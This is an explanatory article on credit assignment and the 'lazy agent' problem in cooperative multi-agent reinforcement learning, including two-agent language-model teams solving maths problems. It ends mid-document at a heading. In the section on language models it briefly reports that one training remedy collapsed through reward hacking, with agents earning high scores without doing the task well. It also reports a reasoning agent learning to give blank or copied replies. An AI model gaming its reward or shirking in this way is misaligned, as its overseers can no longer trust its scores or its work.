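# Multi-agent credit assignment and free-riding in cooperative reinforcement learning

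## Learning from one shared reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment changes, and it receives a number, the reward, that measures how good the result was. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several agents in one environment. In the cooperative case, every agent receives the same reward, called the team reward, for what they all achieve together.

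Suppose two robots clear a warehouse floor, and the team scores one point for each box that either brings to the door. One robot turns away from a box right in front of it just as the other delivers a box. Both receive the point, and because the first robot learns only from this shared reward, it becomes more likely to turn away from boxes. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) describe this case in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, with two agents that collect resources on a grid.

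Credit assignment means working out how much each agent's action contributed to the team reward. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, 2018) traces the problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, who asked how the parts of a system should share the credit for its success. When credit assignment fails, an agent may learn to contribute little while its teammates earn the reward. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls this the "lazy agent" problem.

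If each robot had its own count of boxes, we could add the counts to get the team's score, but we can't recover the counts from the score. A score of 10 could mean that two robots contributed 5 boxes each or that one contributed all 10. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) describes the step from individual rewards to a team reward as one-way for this reason. *COSAC* (2026), which covers both classical agents and teams of language models, therefore treats individual credit as underdetermined by the shared reward.

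### The cooperative model

Most work in the field uses a model with a long name, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In the version that Amato (2026) gives in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, it has these parts:

- a set of $n$ agents, numbered $i = 1, \dots, n$;
- a set of states, where a state $s$ is the full, true condition of the environment;
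- a set of actions for each agent, so that the agents' simultaneous choices form a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ for the next state;
- a private observation $o_i$ for each agent after each step;
- one reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, whose value $r$ goes to every agent;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets the weight of later rewards, and often a fixed number of steps.

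Agent $i$ chooses its actions based on its history $h_i$, the record of its own past actions and observations, without seeing the state. Its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action. Because the agents choose separately, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities.

The agents try to maximise the expected discounted return, the sum of the team rewards from the present step onward:

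$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, while with $\gamma = 1$ a reward at the end of the day counts as much as one now.

Three quantities built on the return come up in nearly every method. The action value $Q$ is the return that the team can expect if it takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ and follows its policies afterwards:

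$$Q(s, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s, \mathbf{a}_t = \mathbf{a}\right]$$

The value $V$ is the average of $Q$ over the joint actions that the team might take, weighted by how likely the policies make each one:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a} \sim \pi}\left[Q(s, \mathbf{a})\right]$$

The advantage $A$ is how much better a particular joint action is than that average:

$$A(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - V(s)$$

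A critic is a learned function that estimates $Q$ or $V$. Amato writes them with the agents' joint history in place of $s$, and warns that a critic using only the state can be unsound when the agents cannot see that state. The simpler notation with $s$ causes no problems in small examples.

Many methods improve the policies by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change of a policy's parameters raises the expected return $J$ fastest. For agent $i$, with policy parameters $\psi_i$, the policy gradient is

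$$\nabla_{\psi_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s, \mathbf{a})\, \nabla_{\psi_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\right]$$

The second factor is the change that would make the action just taken more likely, and $Q$ scales that change. REINFORCE, one of the oldest such methods, replaces $Q$ with the observed return $G_t$.

Since returns vary a great deal from one run to the next, practitioners usually subtract a baseline $b$ from $Q$. This leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on agent $i$'s own action. The extra term averages to $b$ times the gradient of the sum of the action probabilities, and that sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. Choosing $V$ as the baseline turns $Q$ into the advantage $A$.

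The gradient formula also shows that, on average, the team reward pushes each agent in the right direction. The joint policy is a product of the agents' policies, so its logarithm is a sum in which agent $i$'s parameters appear in only one term. If every agent follows its own gradient using the plain team reward, the team therefore follows the joint gradient. This result, which Amato credits to Peshkin and colleagues (2000), guarantees reaching a local optimum, provided that all agents update at the same time on the same data.

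The problem is in the individual samples, because the weight on agent $i$'s action also depends on everything its teammates did. Kapoor reports a result by Lowe and colleagues (2017) for a simple setting where each of $N$ agents picks one of two actions at random. The probability that a single sample gives a step in the correct direction shrinks in proportion to $0.5^N$. A local optimum may also be poor, with some agents contributing nothing.

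### What each agent may know during training

The simplest arrangement is a team of independent learners, where each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats its teammates as part of the environment. In independent Q-learning, for instance, agent $i$ keeps an estimate $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ for its own actions only. After each step, it moves that estimate towards the team reward plus the discounted value of its best next action. The team reward depends on everyone's actions, but agent $i$ sees only its own actions.

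As teammates change their policies, an independent learner starts to receive different rewards for the same action in the same situation, so independent Q-learning may never converge. Agents can also fail to coordinate even when their estimates are accurate. For example, two robots that meet in a narrow corridor must both keep left or both keep right. Each side is equally good from either robot's point of view, so their separate estimates tie, and the robots can still collide.

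At the other extreme, one controller could gather all observations and choose every action. This makes the team a single large agent, but Maisonhaute and colleagues point out that $N$ agents with ten actions each have $10^N$ joint actions. Central control also requires constant communication while the team is working.

Most current methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use every agent's observations and actions, and sometimes the true state. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) train one central critic and use it to improve separate policies. The finished agents do not need the critic. Sunehag and colleagues instead learn a separate value for each agent and add these values together during training.

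A critic that sees all the actions may, however, predict the team's return very well and still not assign credit, because it produces one number for the whole team. Credit assignment depends on how a method turns that prediction into a separate number for each agent. Amato notes that methods with a central critic are, under mild assumptions, theoretically equivalent to their fully decentralised counterparts, and that in practice they often perform about the same and sometimes worse.

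### Credit over time and credit across agents

Credit assignment is also a problem for a single agent. A chess program receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, only at the end of the game. After a win, the program has to work out which earlier moves deserve reinforcement, since the last move is unlikely to be the only good one. This problem is called temporal credit assignment. The usual solution is temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction of the result toward the prediction made one step later, so that the final result gradually affects the predictions for earlier moves.

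When a team shares one reward, credit has to be assigned to agents as well as to moments in time. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term structural credit assignment for dividing credit among agents. If the two warehouse robots receive their score only at the end of a shift, the learning algorithm has to work out both which hour went well and which robot was responsible.

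Methods that divide credit across time do not automatically divide it across agents, or vice versa. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that AREL, an earlier method that spreads a delayed team reward over the steps of a run, handles the timing but does not fully capture what each agent contributed. The paper proposes a competing method, so its authors have an interest in showing this weakness. In tasks that last a single step, timing is not an issue, and the only question is which agent earned the reward.

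### Three things called credit

Researchers use the word "credit" for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them up.

Credit most commonly means a learning signal. *LangMARL* (2026) defines credit assignment as constructing a signal for each agent from the shared team reward. This signal then replaces $Q$ in the agent's policy gradient. A signal is good if it helps agents learn faster or reach better policies, even if it doesn't accurately measure their contributions. For example, subtracting the baseline changes every number an agent receives but not the average direction of learning.

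Credit can also mean an incentive, a reward that determines what the agent prefers. A good incentive ensures that the behaviour that earns an agent the most also serves the team best. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) give the example of a football team whose players start to receive a bonus for each goal they score themselves. A player who used to pass whenever that made a goal more likely may now prefer to shoot. *F2A2* (2020) argues more generally that individual rewards usually fail to encourage an agent to make a sacrifice that would help the team.

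In its remaining sense, credit is a causal account of something that happened. *Challenges in Credit Assignment* comes close to this when it describes the problem as determining which agents, actions or components contributed to an observed outcome. For example, an engineer assigning credit or blame for a dropped crate needs to know whether it would still have fallen if one of the robots had acted differently.

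A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. An equal split gives each of $n$ agents the team reward divided by $n$. This aligns the agents' incentives with the team's, because whatever maximises an agent's share also maximises the total. But the signal is as noisy as the undivided reward, and it doesn't show who caused the result, since an agent that did nothing receives the same share as one that did all the work. The football bonus, by contrast, gives the scorer a clear signal and identifies part of the cause, though it leaves out the player who made the pass. Its weakness is the incentive, because what maximises a player's bonus may not maximise the team's reward.

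### Three small games

Three two-agent games allow methods to be compared on the same numbers. In each game, agents 1 and 2 simultaneously choose to work (W) or idle (I). The game then ends, and both receive the team reward in the table. The first letter in each pair is agent 1's choice. Working carries no penalty of its own.

| Joint action | Additive | Both-needed | One-suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
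| WW | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| WI | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| IW | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| II | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the additive game, the robots' contributions add up, as when two robots clear separate piles of six and four boxes. In the both-needed game, the job takes both robots, as when they lift a heavy crate together. In the one-suffices game, either robot can do the whole job, such as switching off an alarm, and the second robot adds nothing.

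When both agents work, each receives 10 in all three games. But if agent 1 had idled while agent 2 worked, the team would have received 4 in the additive game, 0 in the both-needed game, and still 10 in the one-suffices game. An agent that knows only its own action and the reward of 10 cannot tell which of the three games it is playing.

Repeated play reveals the difference, but with a lot of noise. Suppose that in the additive game agent 1 works half the time at random. Agent 2 then receives 10 or 4 when it works, an average of 7, and 6 or 0 when it idles, an average of 3. Over many plays, working is clearly better, as the result on gradients implies. But if agent 2 compares just one play of each, idling looks better a quarter of the time, when agent 2 worked alone for 4 and idled beside a working partner for 6.

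Subtracting the value $V$ does not fix this. If both agents work half the time, $V$ is 5 in the additive game, 2.5 in the both-needed game and 7.5 in the one-suffices game. The advantage of WW is then 5, 7.5 and 2.5, so it differs between the games, but within each game both agents still receive the same number. If agent 1 works and agent 2 idles in the additive game, the reward is 6, the advantage is +1, and the update makes agent 2 more likely to idle. If agent 2 works alone, the reward is 4, the advantage is −1, and the update makes agent 2 less likely to work.

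## Why some agents stay idle

In the additive game, the misleading updates average out over many plays, and both agents learn to work. In larger tasks, an agent can become idle and stay that way for several reasons. Its early attempts may hurt the team, its effect on the reward may be hard to distinguish from everyone else's, a teammate may already do the job, or the agent may be penalized for its effort while others share the benefit. These causes produce similar behaviour but need different remedies.

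### Early attempts that hurt the team

Sunehag and colleagues trained a central controller for pairs of agents in small mazes. It learned inefficient policies in which one agent did the work and the other stayed idle. In their explanation, this starts when one agent gets slightly ahead and learns something useful. The other agent's exploration then gets in its way and lowers the team reward, so training discourages that exploration.

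For example, a two-player football team might learn from the number of goals it scores. If one player has become the better scorer, shots by the weaker player lead to worse results on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot.

Suppose the stronger player scores with half of its shots and the weaker player with a fifth. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of passing, the team loses 0.3 goals on average. That estimate is accurate, so more data or a better critic would not change it. But with practice the weaker player might also learn to score with half of its shots, and a team with two good scorers might do better than one with a single good scorer. The weaker player can only improve by shooting, which lowers the team's reward in the short term. The team is stuck in a poor local optimum, which the result on gradients allows.

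Two equally unskilled agents can get stuck in a similar way in the both-needed game. Suppose each agent that works reduces the team's reward by 2, perhaps because it uses electricity. If the teammate works with probability $p$, working changes the team's reward by $10p - 2$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.2. Two agents that each start out working a tenth of the time will therefore learn to idle and earn 0, although they would earn $10 - 4 = 6$ if they both worked.

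One precaution is to train a single network for both agents. Sunehag and colleagues call the resulting property agent invariance, meaning that if the agents swap observations, they also swap actions. This prevents one agent from becoming skilled while the other remains a beginner. Because some tasks need specialised roles, they also test agents that receive a role label with their observations, which lets the agents behave differently. Their main remedy is value decomposition, which learns a separate value for each agent.

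### Rewards that come from everyone else

An agent may also fail to learn because it cannot detect its own effect. Suppose that each of $n$ agents adds either +1 or −1 to the team reward, at random and independently of the others. Each contribution has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent contributions add, so the team reward has a variance of $n$. Any one agent's action explains only $1/n$ of that variance.

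To find out which action is better, an agent could try each one in half of $m$ plays and compare the average rewards. The true difference is 2. The other agents add a variance of $n-1$ to every play, so the standard error of the measured difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{m/2} + \frac{n-1}{m/2}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{m}}$$

The agent needs $m = 4(n-1)$ plays for the true difference to be twice as large as this error. This number grows roughly in proportion to team size, from 4 plays in a team of 2 to 40 in a team of 11 and 400 in a team of 101.

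The growth is much faster when the agents depend on each other. In a ten-agent version of the both-needed game, where all ten must work, a team whose members each work half the time succeeds on average once in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ plays. Until the team first succeeds, no agent learns anything about the value of working.

Agents often cannot see what their teammates are doing, which makes the noise harder to explain. Sunehag and colleagues call rewards that come from teammates' unobserved behaviour "spurious rewards". They cite Claus and Boutilier, who showed in 1998 that independent Q-learners cannot tell a teammate's experiments from randomness in the environment. Those learners failed to solve a game with only two agents and three actions each.

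When noise prevents an agent from learning about its own effect, the agent keeps its initial behaviour or drifts at random. This does not in itself favour idling over working, but useful work usually takes a particular sequence of actions and most random behaviour achieves nothing, so an agent that never finds the sequence will contribute little.

### When idling is best for the team

In the one-suffices game, an agent's work matters only if its teammate idles. If the teammate works with probability $p$, the agent adds $10(1-p)$ to the expected team reward by working. This is 5 when $p = 0.5$, 1 when $p = 0.9$, and 0 when $p = 1$. As one agent becomes more reliable, the other has less incentive to learn to work.

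Whether this is a problem depends on how much reward the team loses for each agent that works. If it loses nothing, the team earns 10 with either one or two workers, and the only drawback of having an idle agent is that nobody can step in if the reliable agent breaks down. If it loses 2 per worker, the idle agent is doing the right thing, because the team earns $10 - 2 = 8$ with one worker and $10 - 4 = 6$ with two. When $p = 0.9$, a second worker would add 1 to the team's reward and subtract 2.

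An idle agent is therefore a lazy agent only if the team would do better with its help. Forcing every agent to work in this game lowers the team reward from 8 to 6.

Agent invariance also becomes a disadvantage here. Two agents with identical policies and observations cannot agree that one of them will work, so the best they can do is to choose at random, independently of each other. If each works with probability $p$, the expected team reward is

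$$10\left(1-(1-p)^2\right) - 4p$$

This reaches its maximum of 6.4 at $p = 0.8$. With role labels, the same network could make one agent work and leave the other idle, which would give 8.

### Effort that costs the agent itself

So far, every penalty has been part of the shared reward, so each agent's incentives have matched the team's. Free-riding in the strict sense requires a penalty that reduces only the individual agent's reward.

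Suppose each of two agents can make an effort that adds 6 to the team's output but lowers the agent's own reward by 4. Each effort creates a net gain of 2. But if the agents split the output equally, an agent gets only 3 from its own effort, so it loses 1 by working, whatever its teammate does. Both agents therefore shirk and receive nothing, even though each would receive 2 (half of 12, minus 4) if both worked. If each agent instead received the full 6 that its effort produces, both would work.

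Economists study this as a case of moral hazard, in which pay cannot depend on effort because nobody can observe it. The classic treatment is by Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. The lecture notes by Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, set out the model. Agent $i$ chooses an effort $a_i$ at a private cost $v_i(a_i)$, and the team produces an output $x$ that depends on everyone's effort. Only the output is visible. A sharing rule pays agent $i$ an amount $s_i(x)$, and the payments must add up to the output:

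$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x) = x$$

A sharing rule has a balanced budget if the agents' shares always add up to the team's whole output. The best efforts for the team maximise this output minus the sum of the agents' private costs. Holmstrom showed that no sharing rule with a balanced budget makes these efforts an equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its own effort alone.

The reason is easiest to see when all the quantities change smoothly. At the best efforts, a little more effort by agent $i$ must add as much to the output as it costs:

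$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i)$$

Agent $i$, however, stops where the increase in its own pay equals the cost:

$$s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i)$$

The two conditions agree for every agent only if each $s_i'(x) = 1, so that each agent keeps all of any extra output it produces. But if the payments add up to $x$, the slopes $s_i'(x)$ add up to 1, so they cannot all be 1 when there are two or more agents.

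Holmstrom's solution is to have an outside party, the principal, pay the agents amounts that don't always add up to the team's output. In the example, the principal could pay each agent 6 if the output reaches 12 and nothing otherwise. If one agent works, the other would then save 4 by shirking but lose 6 in pay. The principal must keep the 6 units produced when only one agent works, because the agents would otherwise prefer to share them. Holmstrom concludes that firms whose owners and workers are partly separate have an advantage over partnerships that distribute their output among the members.

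The drawback of such a scheme for learning agents is that it turns the task into a both-needed game. An agent that works alone loses 4 and receives nothing, so working is better than idling only if its teammate works more than two-thirds of the time, and agents that start out idle would remain idle.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that Holmstrom's solution works for risk-neutral agents but not generally for risk-averse ones. With risk-averse agents, a balanced budget can sometimes succeed through a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one agent after a poor result. Standard reinforcement learning agents are risk-neutral because they maximise expected return, so Holmstrom's version fits them better.

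Cooperative reinforcement learning avoids the problem because the training program can give every agent the full team reward instead of dividing it. If two agents produce an output of 12, each receives a reward of 12. The rewards total 24, but they aren't money, so nobody has to supply the extra 12. Each agent's reward then rises by 1 for every extra unit of output, which can't happen for both agents under a balanced budget. An agent that loses 4 by working still works, because its work adds the full 6 to its reward.

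Splitting the team reward equally among agents is harmless when they have no costs of their own, but it leads to free-riding when they do. Giving each agent the full reward removes this reason to shirk, but it doesn't address noise or early attempts that hurt the team.

### Paying agents for their own results

An alternative is to reward each agent only for what it achieves itself. An idle agent then receives nothing, and teammates' actions add less noise to each agent's reward. But as with the football bonus, agents lose their reason to make sacrifices for the team.

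If a warehouse robot holds a door open, it delivers two fewer boxes, but its teammate delivers three more. The team gains one box, but a robot rewarded only for its own deliveries would not hold the door. Adding the team reward to the individual one may not be enough. If the robot's reward is the team's count plus $w$ times its own count, holding the door changes that reward by $1 - 2w$, which is positive only when $w$ is below one half.

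*Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (Mao, Gong and Xiao, 2020) compared these options on simulated computer networks. The agents were routers that decided how to divide traffic among several paths. The goal was to keep the busiest link as lightly loaded as possible, so the global reward was 1 minus that link's load. One local reward used only the links directly attached to a router, and another used all the links the router could send traffic over. The mixed rewards added a local reward to the global one. In the adaptive versions, the weight of the local part shrank during training until the global reward dominated.

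They ran each reward ten times on each of three networks. The table gives the share of runs that converged, followed by the load on the busiest link, where lower is better.

| Reward | Simple network | Moderate network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 30%, 0.767 | 30%, 0.733 | 10%, 0.800 |
| Local, attached links | 50%, 0.800 | 40%, 0.725 | 30%, 0.750 |
| Local, reachable links | 50%, 0.740 | 50%, 0.620 | 20%, 0.700 |
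| Mixed, attached links | 60%, 0.767 | 50%, 0.640 | 50%, 0.720 |
| Mixed, reachable links | 80%, 0.750 | 90%, 0.678 | 30%, 0.733 |
| Adaptive, attached links | 70%, 0.700 | 70%, 0.671 | 60%, 0.733 |
| Adaptive, reachable links | 90%, 0.729 | 90%, 0.725 | 50%, 0.650 |

The global reward converged least often on every network, and the mixed and adaptive rewards generally did better than either of their components alone. The results for load are less clear. On the moderate network, a purely local reward produced the lowest load.

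The failures under the attached-links reward show that a local reward can leave out important links. In most of the failed runs on the simple network, the most or least loaded link was two steps away from the nearest learning router. That link did not count towards the router's reward, so the router had no incentive to protect it.

These results are suggestive at best. With ten runs, a difference of 10 percentage points reflects the outcome of a single run, and Mao and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary. They expect a global reward to encourage laziness, but they did not measure whether any router was idle. Noise alone could explain why the global reward did so badly.

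### Idle agents in teams of language models

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found idle agents in pairs of language models that solve math problems. They studied ReMA, an existing training method in which a planning agent breaks down the problem and monitors progress while a reasoning agent carries out the steps. The agents take turns and are rewarded only for the final answer. Both use the same model weights but receive different instructions. The instructions work like role labels, so sharing weights did not keep the agents equally active.

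In one example, the pair had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planning agent did the whole calculation itself, overlooked the second E and got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent replied with a blank message and then repeated 2,520 as the final answer.

To measure idleness, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one agent's step while the model produced the next step, then measured how much its predictions changed. A small change means the step had little influence. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, while the planning agent's influence grew.

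The Dr. MAMR paper compares four configurations on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The untrained pair scored 75.0%. After ReMA training, it scored 74.4%, and with added instructions against trivial replies, 75.6%. The drop from 75.0% to 74.4% is only three problems, far too few to show that training made the pair worse. The fourth configuration scored 78.4%. The accompanying text describes only the first three, but the fourth is almost certainly the paper's own method, Dr. MAMR, which scores 78.6% in the main results, a difference of one problem.

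Across seven benchmarks, a single seven-billion-parameter model averaged 55.1% after ordinary training. With the same base model, ReMA averaged 52.0% and Dr. MAMR 58.4%. ReMA also averaged less than the single model at the other two model sizes, so adding a second agent did not improve its overall performance.

#### The effect of dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace the idleness to a detail of the training objective. The training method, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes several attempts at the same question. An attempt's advantage depends on how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. In the multi-turn version, the algorithm applies this advantage to every turn and divides by the number of turns $T$, so that long conversations do not dominate. If $Z_t$ is the update that turn $t$ would otherwise produce, the actual update is

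$$g_t = \frac{Z_t}{T}$$

Their theorem compares a short attempt and a long one that start the same way and earn the same reward. Unless $Z_t$ is larger in the long attempt by at least the ratio of the two lengths, the short attempt produces the larger update. For example, if both attempts have an advantage of +1, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in a two-turn attempt and 1/6 in a six-turn attempt, so the short attempt receives three times as much reinforcement per turn. Attempts with blank or copied replies had fewer turns on average during the first 20 training steps, so they conclude that training favours laziness.

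They also claim that the bias holds when both advantages are negative, because the shorter attempt is then "penalized less", but the formula implies the opposite. With an advantage of −1, each turn gets −1/2 in the short attempt and −1/6 in the long one. The proof in the appendix does not support the claim either, because it compares only the sizes of the updates, not their signs.

Dividing by $T$ favours short attempts on average only if they already succeed more often than long ones. If short and long attempts at a question succeed equally often, the advantages average zero for both, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. The division then makes both the rewards and the penalties larger for short attempts, and these cancel out. If lazy attempts fail more often, the division discourages them more strongly. The paper shows that lazy attempts were shorter, but not that they were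 more successful.

Experiments suggest that the division is harmful. Putting it back into Dr. MAMR lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 47.9% on OlympiadBench and from 62.5% to 55.0% on AMC23, two sets of competition problems. But this test measured accuracy rather than influence, so it does not show that the division causes idleness.

Redundancy is another possible cause. The planning agent is the same model as the reasoning agent, so it can do the calculations itself. Once it does, as in the ELLIPSE example, the reasoning agent has little left to add, and a blank reply does not hurt the team's performance. This is the one-suffices game with a high value of $p$.

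#### Rewarding influence

Dr. MAMR removes the division and adds a bonus for influence. For each step, it compares the probability of the next message with and without that step in the conversation. It then averages the result over steps with nearly the same meaning in other attempts, so the score depends less on wording. Without the influence bonus, accuracy on OlympiadBench fell to 45.3%. As printed, the formula gives a negative score to a step that makes the next message more likely, which would penalise useful steps. This is probably a notation error, since both agents' influence grew during training.

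The method also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier replies and start again. The agent first learned this from examples prepared with GPT-4o, so part of the improvement over ReMA may come from this extra training rather than from less idleness.

A simpler remedy used a separate model to score each turn, but training collapsed after about 30 steps. The paper attributes the collapse to reward hacking, in which agents learn to earn high scores without doing the task well.

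### Detecting lazy agents

Other researchers have tried to identify lazy agents during training and change their rewards. *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023) withholds the team reward from agents that had no part in earning it. Each agent has a factor $c_i$, which is 1 if its observations caused the team reward and 0 otherwise. The agents then train with ordinary independent Q-learning, using $c_i r$ in place of the team reward $r$.

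Their notion of cause is Granger causality, a concept from economics. One series of measurements Granger-causes another if its past values improve predictions of the other. Here, the first series is an agent's observations and the second is the team reward.

In one test, four agents hunt two prey on a grid, and at least two agents must work together to catch a prey. Every agent normally receives 5 points for a capture. Under the new rule, an agent receives the points only if it could see a prey just before the capture. This change reportedly improved both the team's performance and the abilities of individual agents.

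Someone who knows the task well has to write the rule, so Pina and colleagues also trained a neural network to find the causal links by itself.

Even a perfect detector of this kind could misjudge an agent, because it uses observations rather than actions. It would give full credit to an agent that stands still and watches the capture, but none to an agent that drove the prey towards its teammates and then lost sight of it. Learning still provably converges under the paper's assumptions, but the agents now maximise a different reward, so the result may not be best for the team.

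In *Lazy Agents*, Liu, Pu and colleagues (2023) define a fully lazy agent by the causal effect of its actions on external states, the parts of the environment outside the agents. To estimate this effect, they train a model to predict how the external states change, then ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Agents receive one extra reward for their individual effect and another for their effect as a team.

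This approach suits tasks with sparse rewards, where the team may act for a long time before it receives a reward. *Lazy Agents* reports that idle agents in such tasks make the team explore less and learn less from what it finds. A reward for changing the environment gives agents something to learn from before the first success. Liu and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on sparse-reward versions of a StarCraft combat benchmark and a football simulator.

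However, an agent can have an effect without being useful. A football player that kicks the ball towards its own goal has a large effect on the external state. A hard-working agent may also seem to have no effect. If both agents work in the one-suffices game, changing either agent's action alone makes no difference to the result, so a test that checks the agents one at a time would classify both as lazy.

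## Difference rewards

A difference reward tests each agent by asking what the team would have earned without its action. The calculation replaces one agent's action with a default action, often "do nothing", keeps everyone else's actions fixed, and subtracts the resulting reward from the one the team actually received. In a task that lasts a single step, agent $i$ receives

$$D_i(\mathbf{a}) = R(\mathbf{a}) - R(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)$$

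where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all agents except $i$, and $c_i$ is agent $i$'s default action. Each agent then runs its usual learning algorithm with $D_i$ in place of the team reward.

Difference rewards come from research at NASA on "collectives", large groups of programs that each learn to maximise their own payoff. The designer must choose the payoffs so that the whole group does well. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer called the difference reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film whose hero sees what his town would be like if he had never lived. The name fits best when the default action amounts to removing the agent. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the same comparison to teams of language models.

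In a one-step task, whatever raises an agent's difference reward raises the team reward by the same amount. The subtracted term contains the default action instead of the agent's real one, so it stays the same whatever the agent does. If agent $i$ switches from $a_i$ to $a_i'$, the subtracted terms cancel:

$$D_i(a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i}) - D_i(a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) = R(a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i}) - R(a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

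A footballer with this reward would still pass whenever passing helped the team more than shooting. The difference reward also removes the reason to shirk in the earlier example of private effort, because an agent that works receives the full 6 it adds to the output.

### The three games

The table shows the calculation for the three games when both agents work and the default is to idle.

| | Additive | Both-needed | One-suffices |
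|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Team reward if agent 1 had idled | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent 1's difference reward | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Team reward if agent 2 had idled | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent 2's difference reward | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Sum of difference rewards | 10 | 20 | 0 |

With the difference reward, agent 2 in the additive game receives 4 whenever it works and 0 whenever it idles, whatever agent 1 does. Comparing one play of each action therefore never misleads agent 2, whereas the same comparison misled it a quarter of the time with the team reward.

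In the both-needed game, each agent receives 10 when both work, because the team would have failed without it. The two rewards add up to twice what the team earned, which does no harm in training. Both agents have a strong reason to keep working, but an agent that works beside an idle teammate receives 0, the same as for idling. The subtracted term in this game is always 0, so the difference reward equals the team reward and the agents learn no faster with it.

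In the one-suffices game, each agent receives 0 when both work, because either could have done the job alone. This gives neither agent a reason to idle, since idling beside a working teammate also earns 0. If one agent stops, the other receives 10 for working and has a strong reason to continue.

If the team loses 2 for each worker, the difference reward at WW becomes $6 - 8 = -2$. Each agent then learns to idle, which is correct as long as only one of them does. If both idle at once, the team earns 0. Gradual learning usually corrects this. Working raises the team's expected reward whenever the teammate works less than 80% of the time, so if both agents fall below that level, both start to work more. Once one works reliably, the other can idle.

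A difference reward of 0 therefore means only that the agent made no difference given what its teammate did. It doesn't measure what the two achieved together. The sums of 10, 20 and 0 show that difference rewards don't divide up the team reward, unlike Shapley values, which also count an agent's contributions to smaller teams.

### Alignment and sensitivity

Wolpert and Tumer judge a payoff by its factoredness and learnability. A payoff is factored if it ranks an agent's possible actions in the same order as the team reward does, with the other agents' actions fixed. Formally, they give each action a percentile score, which is the share of the agent's alternatives that would have done no better, and the payoff is factored if this score always matches the one calculated from the team reward.

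The team reward is trivially factored. Any payoff formed by subtracting a term that does not depend on the agent's own action from the team reward is also factored. This includes the difference reward, whatever default action it uses.

Learnability is how strongly the payoff responds to the agent's own action compared with everyone else's. For a payoff $g_i$ and a particular change of actions, it is the ratio

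$$\frac{\left|g_i(a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) - g_i(a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i})\right|}{\left|g_i(a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) - g_i(a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}')\right|}$$

Wolpert and Tumer average the inverse of this ratio, which they call opacity, over the changes that might occur. In the additive game, the team reward changes by 4 when agent 2 switches and by 6 when agent 1 switches, so the ratio for agent 2 is 4/6. With the difference reward, agent 1's switch has no effect on agent 2's payoff, so the ratio becomes infinite.

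*Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* gives the general reason for the improvement. The numerator of the ratio is the same for both payoffs, because the difference reward changes with the agent's own action exactly as the team reward does. The denominator is usually much smaller for the difference reward, because most of the teammates' contribution appears in both of its terms and cancels.

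The benefit of difference rewards grows with the size of the team. In the earlier example of 101 agents that each add +1 or −1, an agent needed 400 plays to detect its own effect. If −1 is the default action, the agent's difference reward is 2 for playing +1 and 0 for playing −1, whatever the other 100 agents do, so it only needs to play each action once.

Wolpert and Tumer illustrate the two properties with employees paid in company shares. Shares align an employee's interests with the firm's, whatever the firm's size, but in a large firm the employee can hardly see how good work affects the share price. They also note that a payoff generally can't be both factored and completely free of teammates' influence. In the both-needed game, for example, whether an agent should work depends on its teammate.

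### Choosing the default

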